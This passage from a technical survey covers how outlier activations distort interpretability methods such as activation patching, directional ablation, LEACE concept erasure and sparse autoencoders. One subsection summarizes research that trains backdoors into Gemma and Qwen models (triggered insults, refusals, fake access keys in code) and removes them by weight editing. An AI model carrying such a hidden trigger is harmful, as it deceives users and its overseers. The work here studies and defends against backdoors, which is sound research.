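| GPT-2 | 10 of 768 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 of 2,304 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 53 of 5,120 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 4,096 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 of 3,072 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The gains from pinning were modest, and results for both Llama models got slightly worse. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the error came from a single feed-forward network and was spread over many coordinates. Pinning had its largest effect on predictions that were already failing. When the researchers replaced Qwen's averaged attention with a cruder version, pinning raised the cosine averaged over layers from 0.11 to 0.62. For the original prediction, pinning raised it only from 0.82 to 0.83 and increased the relative error from 0.64 to 0.72.

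In this experiment, Adler and colleagues studied predicted hidden states but did not copy values between runs or measure a change in the model's answer. The works discussed so far have measured rescaling after ablations and the harm from mispredicting outliers, but none copied an outlier alone, or everything except an outlier, from one prompt's run to another's. The two distortions in the earlier table follow from the RMSNorm formula, but their size in real patching experiments has not been measured.

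### Interactions that separate patches can miss

In that table, patching the outlier alone raises the signal by 0.063, and patching everything else raises it by 0.128. Patching the whole state raises it by 0.317, which is 0.126 more than the sum of the two. This excess is an interaction, which experiments that patch only one part at a time will not detect.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions such experiments miss. Suppose an earlier component has output a, and a later one has output b = e(a). Patching the earlier component lets the later one recompute, so the experiment stays on the curve b = e(a). Patching the later one leaves a at its original value a₀. Any term that is zero in both situations is invisible. If e is a straight line, ma + c, the simplest such term is

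(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

For an idealized normalization between the two components,

e(a) = β + ωa / √(κa² + ε)

Removing the square root gives (b − β)²(κa² + ε) = ω²a², which has degree 4. Multiplying by (a − a₀) then gives the simplest invisible polynomial, which has degree 5. For the softmax and gated connections Kadu and colleagues analyzed, no polynomial is invisible. Straight-line connections are the worst case, and they get worse with more components. With two components, patching one at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of polynomials of degree 3 or less, and with five it misses 71.4%.

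Normalization doesn't make single patches more informative about an outlier and its neighbors, because they are coordinates of the same hidden state and changing one leaves the other unchanged. In the theorem's terms, their connection is linear with slope zero, so the simplest term that single patches can't detect is the product (a − a₀)(b − b₀). The interaction from a shared divisor is also zero whenever only one of the two changes.

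In trained models, single patches can detect some interactions between components. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2-small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and single patches could in principle detect every interaction of degree 3 or less. However, in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both components together than when they patched one alone.

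To measure an interaction directly, they propose four readings of the output Y:

T(u, v) = [Y(u, v) − Y(0, v)] − [Y(u, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

Here u and v are the replacement values for the two components, and 0 means a component keeps its original value. The first bracket is the effect of changing the first component when the second has also changed, and the second bracket is its effect when the second has not. They applied this to GPT-2-small on the name task, using heads that suppress the repeated name and later heads that copy the other name. The interaction was typically 2.62% of the later head's usual effect, but the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on new prompts met both of its size criteria, but its comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

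Kadu and colleagues replaced whole head outputs, so the small interaction is weak evidence about outlier coordinates. The same four readings would work for an outlier, with u as the outlier coordinate from run B and v as all the other coordinates from that run. Y(u, v) is then the ordinary whole-state patch, so the test needs only two extra runs.

### Patched states the model never produces

A partial patch can also combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, 1.41r from its center. They prove that for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes, some pair of states will produce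 this problem.

Such a state is harmless to many conclusions if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the mean difference moved two class B examples into class A, as intended. For one of them, the entire change came from a unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class, so that result doesn't show how the network normally recognizes class A.

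They also found that several common methods, including mean-difference patching, produce hidden states that differ measurably from natural ones. As a partial remedy, they trained the patched states to stay close to natural states with the same intended properties. On synthetic data, this training reduced the discrepancy from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller discrepancy doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

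The training penalty uses distance and cosine similarity, so an outlier could make this safeguard less sensitive. In the hidden state with one coordinate at 1,000, reversing the sign of all 4,095 others would leave a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. A patched state can therefore look nearly natural by this measure even when the content in all its other coordinates is wrong. Grant and colleagues did not test this case. Standardizing the coordinates first should help.

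### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a single direction v of length 1 changes run A's hidden state to

h′ = h_A + (v · h_B − v · h_A) v

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns v by gradient descent, looking for a direction whose patch changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that success doesn't prove the model uses that direction. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input x′ gives

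((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is now x′, exactly as if the patch had replaced the stored input. But the network normally sends x through the third coordinate, which the patch didn't change. Variation in the ignored coordinate has activated the dormant one instead.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2-small, where a patch's effect was measured as the percentage by which it reduced the logit difference. Copying all the hidden activations of the layer 8 feed-forward network gave −8%, a slight increase in the difference, while copying only their component along a learned direction gave 46.7%. The network's output matrix discards much of that direction, and removing the discarded part cut the effect to 13.5%. A direction learned in the residual stream lost much less in the same kind of test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%.

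Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction play the role of the genuine one. But they argue that in the real cases any such rotation would mix separate components of the model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the problem without a separate dormant mechanism. Let Δ = h_B − h_A, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect (w · d)(d · Δ), and the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the whole-state effect w · Δ. A part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. The largest effect of any single direction is

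½(w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

Training that rewards larger effects pushes the learned direction toward this maximum. On one sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction at the final state changed the output 3.0 times as much as replacing the whole input did. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the natural effect, rather than rewarding larger effects, removed most of these excesses.

The formula suggests that an outlier could create a large excess. Suppose Δ is 10 along an outlier that barely affects the output and 1 along w, which has length 1. Patching the whole state then has an effect of 1, but patching the best single direction has an effect of about 5.5. This is plausible because some models place low weights and gains on their outliers, although neither paper tested it. The risk should be greatest for outlier dimensions that vary between prompts, because a nearly constant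 massive activation adds little to Δ. Reporting the whole-state effect next to the learned direction's effect would show the excess.

### Checks an experimenter can run

The most direct check for rescaling is to freeze the LayerNorm divisors. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this while searching GPT-2-small for backup heads, which take over when the main name-copying heads are missing. It saved every divisor from an intact run, confirmed that reusing them in an intact run reproduced the output to within 0.001, and then reused them after removing the main heads. The AUROC of the score that separates backups from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them.

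An effect that remains when the divisor is frozen can't come from a change in the divisor. In the patching example, freezing the divisor at 15.7 would eliminate the effect of copying the outlier alone. Using run B's divisor of 7.9 would show run B's content at its normal strength.

Erratic patching results in a model with outliers are not always caused by the outliers. Reblitz-Richardson patched the harmful content of requests in two models and measured the change in refusal. In OLMo-3-7B, the average change was a clear −0.083. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change varied in sign across requests, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Llama's coordinate 788 was an obvious possible cause, but the hidden states at the decision token showed no sign of it.

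Measuring a second outcome, Llama's moral judgments, helped to identify the cause. The same patch moved these judgments consistently, so the patch itself worked. The refusal measure was at its ceiling because Llama already refused 83 to 100% of the harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson recommends testing a second outcome whenever a patch gives chaotic results, and choosing prompts for which the first outcome still has room to change.

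The choice of layer can also create a false difference between models. At layer 16, where Llama's answer was already determined, Llama and OLMo differed by 1.03 on a measure comparing the effects of adding and removing harmful content. At layer 12, before either model's answer was determined, they differed by 0.26.

Researchers should also check where a model applies its normalization. OLMo-3 normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. When Reblitz-Richardson summed the components' raw outputs along the refusal direction, the total was 3.05 times the amount added to the stream. Including the normalization brought the ratio to 0.9999. Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each of these failures in only one or two models.

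## Removing a direction as a safety measure

Steering adds a direction to a hidden state, but researchers sometimes want to remove one linked to unwanted behavior so that later layers can't act on it. Directional ablation, h′ = h − (r · h) r, subtracts the component of the hidden state h along a unit vector r. An outlier coordinate can supply almost all of that component.

### Ablation in activations and in weights

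Researchers can ablate a direction in the activations while the model runs, or they can build the removal into the weights. An attention or feed-forward block writes to the residual stream through an output matrix W, which turns the block's internal values z into the update Wz. *Weight orthogonalization* replaces this matrix with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

so that every update is perpendicular to r. As Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, point out, an edit folded into the weights adds no computation when the model runs.

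Ablating an activation removes everything along r that has built up in the residual stream, whereas editing a weight matrix only stops its block from adding more along r. The weight edit therefore does not remove an outlier that an earlier, unedited block added.

### When the outlier drives the projection

Suppose a model has one outlier coordinate with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, and 4,095 ordinary coordinates with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher estimates the mean difference for a concept and gets a real difference of length 10 across the ordinary coordinates, plus a sampling error of 10 in the outlier. With 100 examples per class, an error of 14.1 would be typical. Scaled to length 1, the estimated direction has a weight of 0.71 on the outlier.

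The dot product r · h is then about 707 at a typical token. It varies by about 71 as the outlier varies, while the concept shifts it by only 7. Ablation lowers the outlier from 1,000 to about 500 and also moves every token's ordinary coordinates by about 500 along the concept's true direction. That is 50 times the original gap of 10 between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. The new dot product with r is zero only because the 500 left in the outlier cancels the −500 in the other coordinates.

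Deleting the outlier coordinate would only have rescaled the others, while ablation also shifts them. A much smaller weight on the outlier can cause this shift too. At a weight of 0.064, the subtracted vector is already as long as the vector of ordinary coordinates.

### Measuring from the average instead of zero

Most of this damage comes from the outlier's average. Ablation treats a dot product of zero as neutral, but in the example the neutral value is about 707. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct for this by measuring from a reference state h₀, such as the average hidden state without the concept:

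h′ = h − (r · (h − h₀)) r

Every token now has the same component along r as the reference state. The edit is *affine*, meaning it combines a linear map with a constant.

Marshall and colleagues argue that zero is a poor reference point because typical activations often lie far from it. In a recurrent RWKV model, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the affine version produced coherent text. They did not check whether a few coordinates were responsible, so the result supports the affine correction but doesn't show that outlier dimensions caused the failure.

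The correction can't remove the outlier's variation around its average, and it depends on which tokens are used to compute the reference. A massive activation appears at so few tokens that an average over all tokens barely includes it, so the edit would still subtract nearly the full component at the first token. Leaving that token unedited, or giving it its own reference, avoids this problem.

### LEACE and the smallest sufficient edit

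An edit needs the covariance to account for the outlier's variation. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) present least-squares concept erasure, a method that guarantees *linear guardedness*, meaning that after the edit no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess under any convex loss (which includes the usual losses for training classifiers). They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average hidden state.

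For a concept with two classes, the edit therefore has to cancel the mean difference δ. EleutherAI, which developed the method, describes this as both necessary and sufficient. Plain ablation along δ also cancels it, so the guarantee holds for both methods. They differ in how much else they change.

The LEACE formula is

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance. The formula centers and whitens the hidden state, uses the projection P to pick out the part correlated with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result. With two classes and an invertible covariance, it simplifies to

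h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

The vector w is the linear discriminant from the section on probes. LEACE uses the best probe to measure how far a token lies along the concept, then moves the token along the mean difference. Ablation uses the mean difference for both steps.

Any w would satisfy the guarantee as long as w · δ is not zero, because the class averages always end up equal. The choice affects the mean squared length of the change:

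‖δ‖² · (wᵀΣw) / (w · δ)²

The discriminant minimizes this quantity, and makes the best probe, because it gives little weight to coordinates that vary widely for unrelated reasons. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine edit with the guarantee makes a smaller change on average. This holds for any squared length based on an inner product, so the best edit is the same however heavily that length weights the outlier dimension.

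In the example, the three edits change a hidden state by very different amounts. The table gives root-mean-square lengths.

| Edit | Length of the change | Part in the ordinary coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 711 | 503 |
| Ablation measured from the average | 71 | 50 |
| LEACE | 7.2 | 5.1 |

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain ablation is equivalent to LEACE if the hidden states average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. An outlier dimension usually violates both conditions. Correcting for the average shortens the edit tenfold in the table, and correcting for the covariance shortens it tenfold again.

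Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on seven language models by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. They fitted the edits in layer order because each edit changes the input to later layers. They compared LEACE with removing the same number of random directions and with SAL, an earlier method that does not adjust for the average or the covariance. The table shows the prediction loss for four of the models, in bits per byte of text. The last column shows the loss from guessing each token by its overall frequency.

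| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models, as the theory predicts, although the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using the average from that of using the covariance. LEACE still did considerable damage, leaving Pythia-6.9B worse at predicting text than guessing by frequency. Some loss is unavoidable, since a model needs information about parts of speech to predict text. Belrose and colleagues applied the edits just after the normalization step, so none of the damage within a layer came from changing that step's divisor.

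LEACE makes a smaller edit than the simpler correction used by Marshall and colleagues, but in their preliminary trials it controlled behavior no more consistently and was often worse.

### Where the guarantee stops

Linear guardedness does not guarantee protection against nonlinear classifiers, and a transformer's own layers are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear method without destroying other information, unless the person making the edit knows in detail how the data were generated.

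The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. In the example, the outlier's part of the mean difference is chance error, so on new data ablation leaves 5 of the concept's true difference of 10. With an accurate covariance, LEACE would remove nearly all of that difference but create a difference of 10 in the outlier, which is hard to detect against a standard deviation of 100. However, estimating the covariance accurately requires many examples, and researchers often have fewer examples than coordinates.

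Equal averages over a whole dataset can also hide differences within groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show this with chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They wanted to share numerical representations of the X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, which is much more common among patients with that diagnosis. After they applied LEACE, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

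Equalizing the average scores of images with and without a tube can create a gap between them within each diagnosis. Suppose 80% of images with a tube show the disease, compared with 20% of the others, and a linear score averages 10 points higher for diseased images than for healthy ones. The difference in disease rates alone would put the tube images 6 points higher on average. For the overall averages to be equal, tube images must score 6 points lower than other images with the same diagnosis, and that gap can be used to detect the tube. He and colleagues prove that when the two labels are associated, no edit can remove the tube's linear signal both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis.

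### Removing backdoors from model weights

A *backdoor* is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) removed backdoors by weight orthogonalization. They trained Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B to respond to a trigger by insulting the user, refusing ordinary requests or inserting a fake access key into code. They used two kinds of trigger for each behavior, which gave six backdoors per model.

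To find the backdoor direction, they averaged hidden states over the model's responses to 100 prompts with and without the trigger. Using only response tokens excludes the first token of the prompt, where massive activations usually occur. They then made the difference δ perpendicular to the average ordinary hidden state μ₀ and scaled the result to length 1:

b ∝ δ − [(μ₀ · δ) / ‖μ₀‖²] μ₀

Since b · μ₀ is zero, removing b leaves an average hidden state unchanged, and the edit needs no affine correction. If one outlier dominates μ₀, making b orthogonal to μ₀ also removes almost all of that coordinate from b. Kim and colleagues don't discuss outliers, so this benefit may be accidental. The drawback is that b no longer equals the mean difference, and removing it doesn't provide the LEACE guarantee.

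Removing the backdoor direction b alone weakened other safety behavior. In Gemma with one of the insult backdoors, it raised the rate of harmful responses to harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points. b overlapped with the directions involved in refusing such requests. For that backdoor, its cosine with a set of four refusal directions averaged 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction. A constant outlier probably didn't create this overlap, because the researchers had made the main refusal direction, like b, perpendicular to an average hidden state.

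They therefore protected the four directions. With these as the columns of a matrix R, the edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

The edited matrix has no output along b, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. Like LEACE, the edit measures along one direction and subtracts along another. The subtracted vector has to be longer by a factor of 1/‖u‖, which makes it 24% longer when the cosine is 0.59. Kim and colleagues edited the layers in order and corrected for the effects of earlier edits. The full method cut the increase in harmful responses from 14.0 to 5.8 points, while protecting only one refusal direction cut it to 11.6.

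The next table averages the results over all six backdoors.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success before the edit | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Backdoor success after the edit | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Relative loss of capability | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Change in harmful responses, in points | +3.9 | −3.7 |

The apparent safety gain in Qwen comes from one backdoor, where harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. Harmful responses rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five backdoors. The refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove from Qwen and still succeeded 11.5% and 15.5% of the time, probably because the unwanted behavior closely resembles the behavior the method protects.

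Kim and colleagues compared the weight edit with fine-tuning the models to answer triggered prompts normally, which also requires knowing the trigger. After fine-tuning, backdoor success averaged about 29% in both models. Fine-tuning worked well on insults and refusals, and better than the weight edit on Qwen's refusals, but the code backdoors still succeeded at least 84% of the time. The weight edit reduced their success to zero. It also cut the success of one insult backdoor from 100% to between 0.5 and 5% in each of three other models: a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and two 4-billion-parameter models with backdoors trained into all their weights.

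On harmful requests that the models had previously answered, adding the main refusal direction raised refusals from 1.6 to 34.4% in Gemma and from 0.8 to 38.3% in Qwen. Random vectors of the same length raised them to at most 9.4%. This supports protecting the refusal directions, but the backdoor removal had no matching control, in which a random direction is removed from the weights. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the drop in the backdoor's effect, because the models lost so little capability.

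The choice of layers mattered more. The standard edit covers layers 12 to 34. In Gemma, starting the edit at layer 1 eliminated the insult backdoor but raised the capability loss from 0.2% to between 3.5 and 4.1%. One possible reason is that editing the blocks that write outliers would change those outliers for all later layers. Qwen3-4B would be a good model for testing this because its massive activations form at layer 7, before the standard edit begins.

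The method can be used only after someone has identified the trigger. Kim and colleagues tested only backdoors they had planted themselves, with explicit triggers. Backdoors that occur naturally or are designed to evade detection may not reduce to a single direction.

### Whether safety directions sit on a few coordinates

Safety directions would be more likely to overlap with outlier dimensions if they were concentrated on a few coordinates. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that 51 to 54% of the coordinates held 95% of the squared norm of a refusal direction in four models. On its own, this is weak evidence of concentration, because a direction with random, normally distributed entries needs about 55% of its coordinates to reach the same share.

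Counting the coordinates needed to reach 95% of a direction's squared norm is also a poor way to detect a single large entry. If one coordinate held half the squared norm and the rest were normally distributed, the direction would still need about 44% of its coordinates to reach 95%, even though its weight on that one coordinate would be 0.71, the same as in the ablation example. Checking the direction's entries on the model's known outlier coordinates is simpler and more sensitive.

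## Sparse autoencoders trained on activations with extreme values

Most of the directions in the earlier sections came from examples of a concept that researchers chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns thousands of directions from ordinary text. It is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state from only a few of those directions. Researchers label a direction by looking at the text on which it is active, and sometimes use it as a steering vector. A few tokens with extreme activations can distort both the directions the autoencoder learns and the score researchers use to judge it.

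An encoder computes a weight for every direction, and a decoder adds up the weighted directions:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, or *features*, and the two b terms are constants called biases. The function σ sets most weights to zero, and its TopK version keeps only the k largest. Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

### How extreme tokens dominate the score

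Suppose one token in 100 has the earlier hidden state with a coordinate of 1,000, and the other 99 have norms of 64. A reconstruction error of 10% of the norm gives a squared error of about 10,000 at the extreme token and 41 at an ordinary one, so training is likely to reduce the error at the extreme token first.

The usual score has the same bias. It is the fraction of variance left unexplained, meaning the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the hidden states from their mean. Let w be the share of variance along the first principal component. If the autoencoder rebuilds that component almost perfectly, then

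reported fraction ≈ (1 − w) · (fraction unexplained outside the component)

In the example, w is about 0.71 if the ordinary coordinates average zero. An autoencoder that misses half of everything else would still have an unexplained fraction of only 15%.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in ten models, from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They trained TopK autoencoders on the middle layer of each model, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and 64 active features per token. They repeated the training with different random seeds and counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. To find the 50 most important features, they zeroed each feature in turn and measured how much the language model's loss rose.

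| Model | Variance on first component | Unexplained, as reported | Unexplained outside it | All features shared | Top 50 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
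| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

The Qwen autoencoder has the best reported score in the table but ranks worst when the first component is excluded. In seven of the ten models, the most important features were also less reproducible than features in general.

Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough to remove the dominant component. It cut that component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% or 4% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

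### Why the top features change from run to run

An autoencoder can rebuild a single dominant direction in many ways. Let v be that direction, with length 1, and suppose the hidden state is av. One feature along v is enough, but so are two features that lean to opposite sides of it, where u is any direction at right angles to v:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

When each has a weight of a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. The TopK loss is the same for every choice of u and θ, so different runs can learn different features.

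Zeroing one of the two features leaves the other's component along u uncancelled. With a = 1,000 and θ = 60°, that component has a magnitude of 866, while the token's ordinary coordinates have a combined norm of only 64. The zeroed feature then appears important to the model, even though u was an arbitrary choice.

Two experiments support this explanation. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant component did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. Delisle and Tan also added a penalty on the sum of the weights, a penalty that is smallest when a single feature points along v. In GPT-2, this raised the share of recurring top features from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

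Using zero as the replacement value accounts for some of the instability. When the researchers instead replaced a feature's nonzero weights with other nonzero weights that the feature takes, 83% of GPT-2's top features recurred without any change to the autoencoder, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

Their main remedy, *bypass*, removes the first principal component from the hidden states, trains the autoencoder on the remainder, and adds the component back to the output, so the language model still receives its extreme values. In the seven affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing Qwen's hidden states with the autoencoder's output raised the model's loss by 0.065 with bypass and 0.115 without it.

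Researchers with an already trained autoencoder can get much of this benefit by removing from the importance ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the first component is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9% of the features. Delisle and Tan tested the filtered ranking by editing five of its top features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Filtering raised the edit's success rate from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, the edit worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

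With bypass, probes using 20 features were about as accurate as before, but written descriptions of the top features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B became less predictive of when those features were active.

### Normalization, filtering and whitening

Delisle and Tan also compared bypass with whitening and three other ways of preparing the activations. *Unit-norm scaling* divides each centered hidden state by its norm. *Coordinate normalization* first subtracts the average of the state's coordinates, then does the same. *Filtering* drops tokens from the training data if their norms are above ten times the median. They undid each transformation before measuring the error.

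The table gives the percentage of variance left unexplained outside the first component. Ordinary tokens are those below the filtering cutoff, and a dash means the paper gives no result. Bypass uses 63 features here, so its total of 64 numbers per token matches the standard autoencoder.

| Method | GPT-2, all tokens | GPT-2, ordinary tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, all tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary tokens |
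|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7 | 13.6 | 32.3 | 27.8 |
| Bypass | 13.4 | 13.4 | 20.2 | 23.6 |
| Unit-norm scaling | 13.8 | – | – | – |
| Coordinate normalization | 13.8 | – | 47.4 | – |
| Filtering | 7,687 | 13.4 | 25,329 | 34.3 |
| Whitening | 13.4 | 13.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 |

For GPT-2, filtering is slightly better than the other methods on ordinary tokens but by far the worst across all tokens. An autoencoder that never trained on extreme tokens makes enormous errors on them, and because the errors are squared, a few tokens determine the whole score. The ordinary-token score is relevant to someone who will leave the extreme tokens alone, but someone who replaces every hidden state with the autoencoder's output needs the all-token score. Replacing every hidden state in GPT-2 gave a loss of 5.32 with the filtered autoencoder and 4.11 with the standard one.

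The same problem affects published autoencoders. Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Qwen models, was trained on data with extreme tokens removed. On all tokens, one of these autoencoders did worse than always guessing the average hidden state. After Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms, the same autoencoder left 24% of the variance unexplained.

Filtering did not help Qwen2.5-7B even on ordinary tokens. Judging from the reported and corrected scores, the first component still holds about 95% of the variance below the cutoff, compared with about 30% in GPT-2. Removing the largest tokens evidently leaves many others with sizable values along the same direction.

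Scaling to unit norm has a different weakness. It turns the example's extreme token into a vector with 0.998 in the large coordinate and a combined norm of 0.064 in all the others. An error of 0.05 is small relative to the whole vector, but it becomes an error of 50 when the scaling is undone, almost as large as the token's ordinary content.

Whitening shows that the choice of directions matters as well as the choice of tokens. In Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value. It removes the first component's extra weight in training, so the autoencoder reconstructs that component less precisely, and the total error magnifies that imprecision.

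This version of whitening may work in Qwen because it acts much like bypass. Before dividing, Delisle and Tan added 0.0001 times the largest variance to every variance. In Qwen, that constant is roughly 300 times the average variance of the components other than the first. Whitening therefore shrinks the first component greatly and leaves most of the others close to their original proportions.

### Scoring features by direction

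Another approach is to change how the encoder detects a feature. The usual score is the dot product of an encoder direction w and the activation h, which equals ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(w, h). At the same cosine, the example's extreme token scores 15.7 times as high as an ordinary token because of its larger norm. RMSNorm removes this difference in norm before the next layer uses the activation.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with

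score = e^b · ‖h‖^a · cos(w, h) + bias

The score does not depend on the norm when a = 0, and it is a dot product up to a constant factor when a = 1. The researchers learned a during training, either as one value shared by all features or as a separate value for each. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the learned shared value was 0.26. The separate values averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

Standard and cosine autoencoders each explained about 77% of the variance overall. But on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, the standard autoencoder's output was 9.5 times as long as its input. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, it scored −184 on these tokens, while the cosine versions scored 0.25 and 0.33.

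The score of −184 is hard to reconcile with the overall result. If both scores covered the same tokens in the same way, the highest-norm quarter could have at most about 1/800 of the overall variance, even though it contains the extreme tokens. The two scores probably cover different tokens or average them differently. The standard autoencoder fails in a similar way to Delisle and Tan's filtered autoencoders, so it may have been trained on few extreme tokens.

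*Sparse probing* tests whether a single feature can identify a concept. Average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 66.7% with the standard score to 81.3% with the cosine score, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. Language identification improved most, from 64.4% to 99.2%. The size of the average gap is uncertain because, in three shorter experiments with the same stated settings, the standard autoencoder scored 53.0%, 69.4% and 73.1%, and the cosine version led by 7 to 12 points.

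Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the gap to features that the standard autoencoder never learns. Only 13.4% of its 64,450 live features (those that are ever active) have a close match in the cosine autoencoder, and they conclude that only these encode direction, while the rest mainly encode norm. But an unmatched feature need not encode norm. Delisle and Tan found that even two standard autoencoders for the same model often share only about half their features. Better evidence that the unmatched features encode norm is that 86% of their activations fell in the highest-norm quarter, compared with 57% for the cosine autoencoder's unmatched features.

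One of their controls also suggests that the standard autoencoder had learned more than they credit it with. When they computed a trained standard autoencoder's feature scores with the cosine formula, without retraining it, sparse-probing accuracy rose from 69.4 to 76.3%, almost matching the 76.6% of an autoencoder trained with that formula. The useful directions were apparently already there, but the dot product obscured them. Reconstruction got worse, however, with explained variance falling from 71 to 60%.

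An autoencoder that discarded the norm completely, using a pure cosine score with no adjustable scale, explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its features were never active. Its small weights could not rebuild vectors with norms in the hundreds. Saving the norm separately and restoring it after decoding prevents this. The norm can also carry useful information. The standard score did 3.5 points better on sentiment, and the cosine score lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm.

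Cosine scoring also leaves the dominant direction in place. The example's extreme token still has a cosine of almost 1 with the axis of its large coordinate, so features along that axis would still score highest for that token. Combining cosine scoring with bypass would address both problems, but neither paper tested this.

### Decomposing a steering vector

A steering vector can cause the opposite problem, because it has a much smaller norm than the hidden states an autoencoder was trained on. Researchers would like to break steering vectors into labeled features to learn what they do. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* with a mean-difference vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they also ran a zero vector through the autoencoder.

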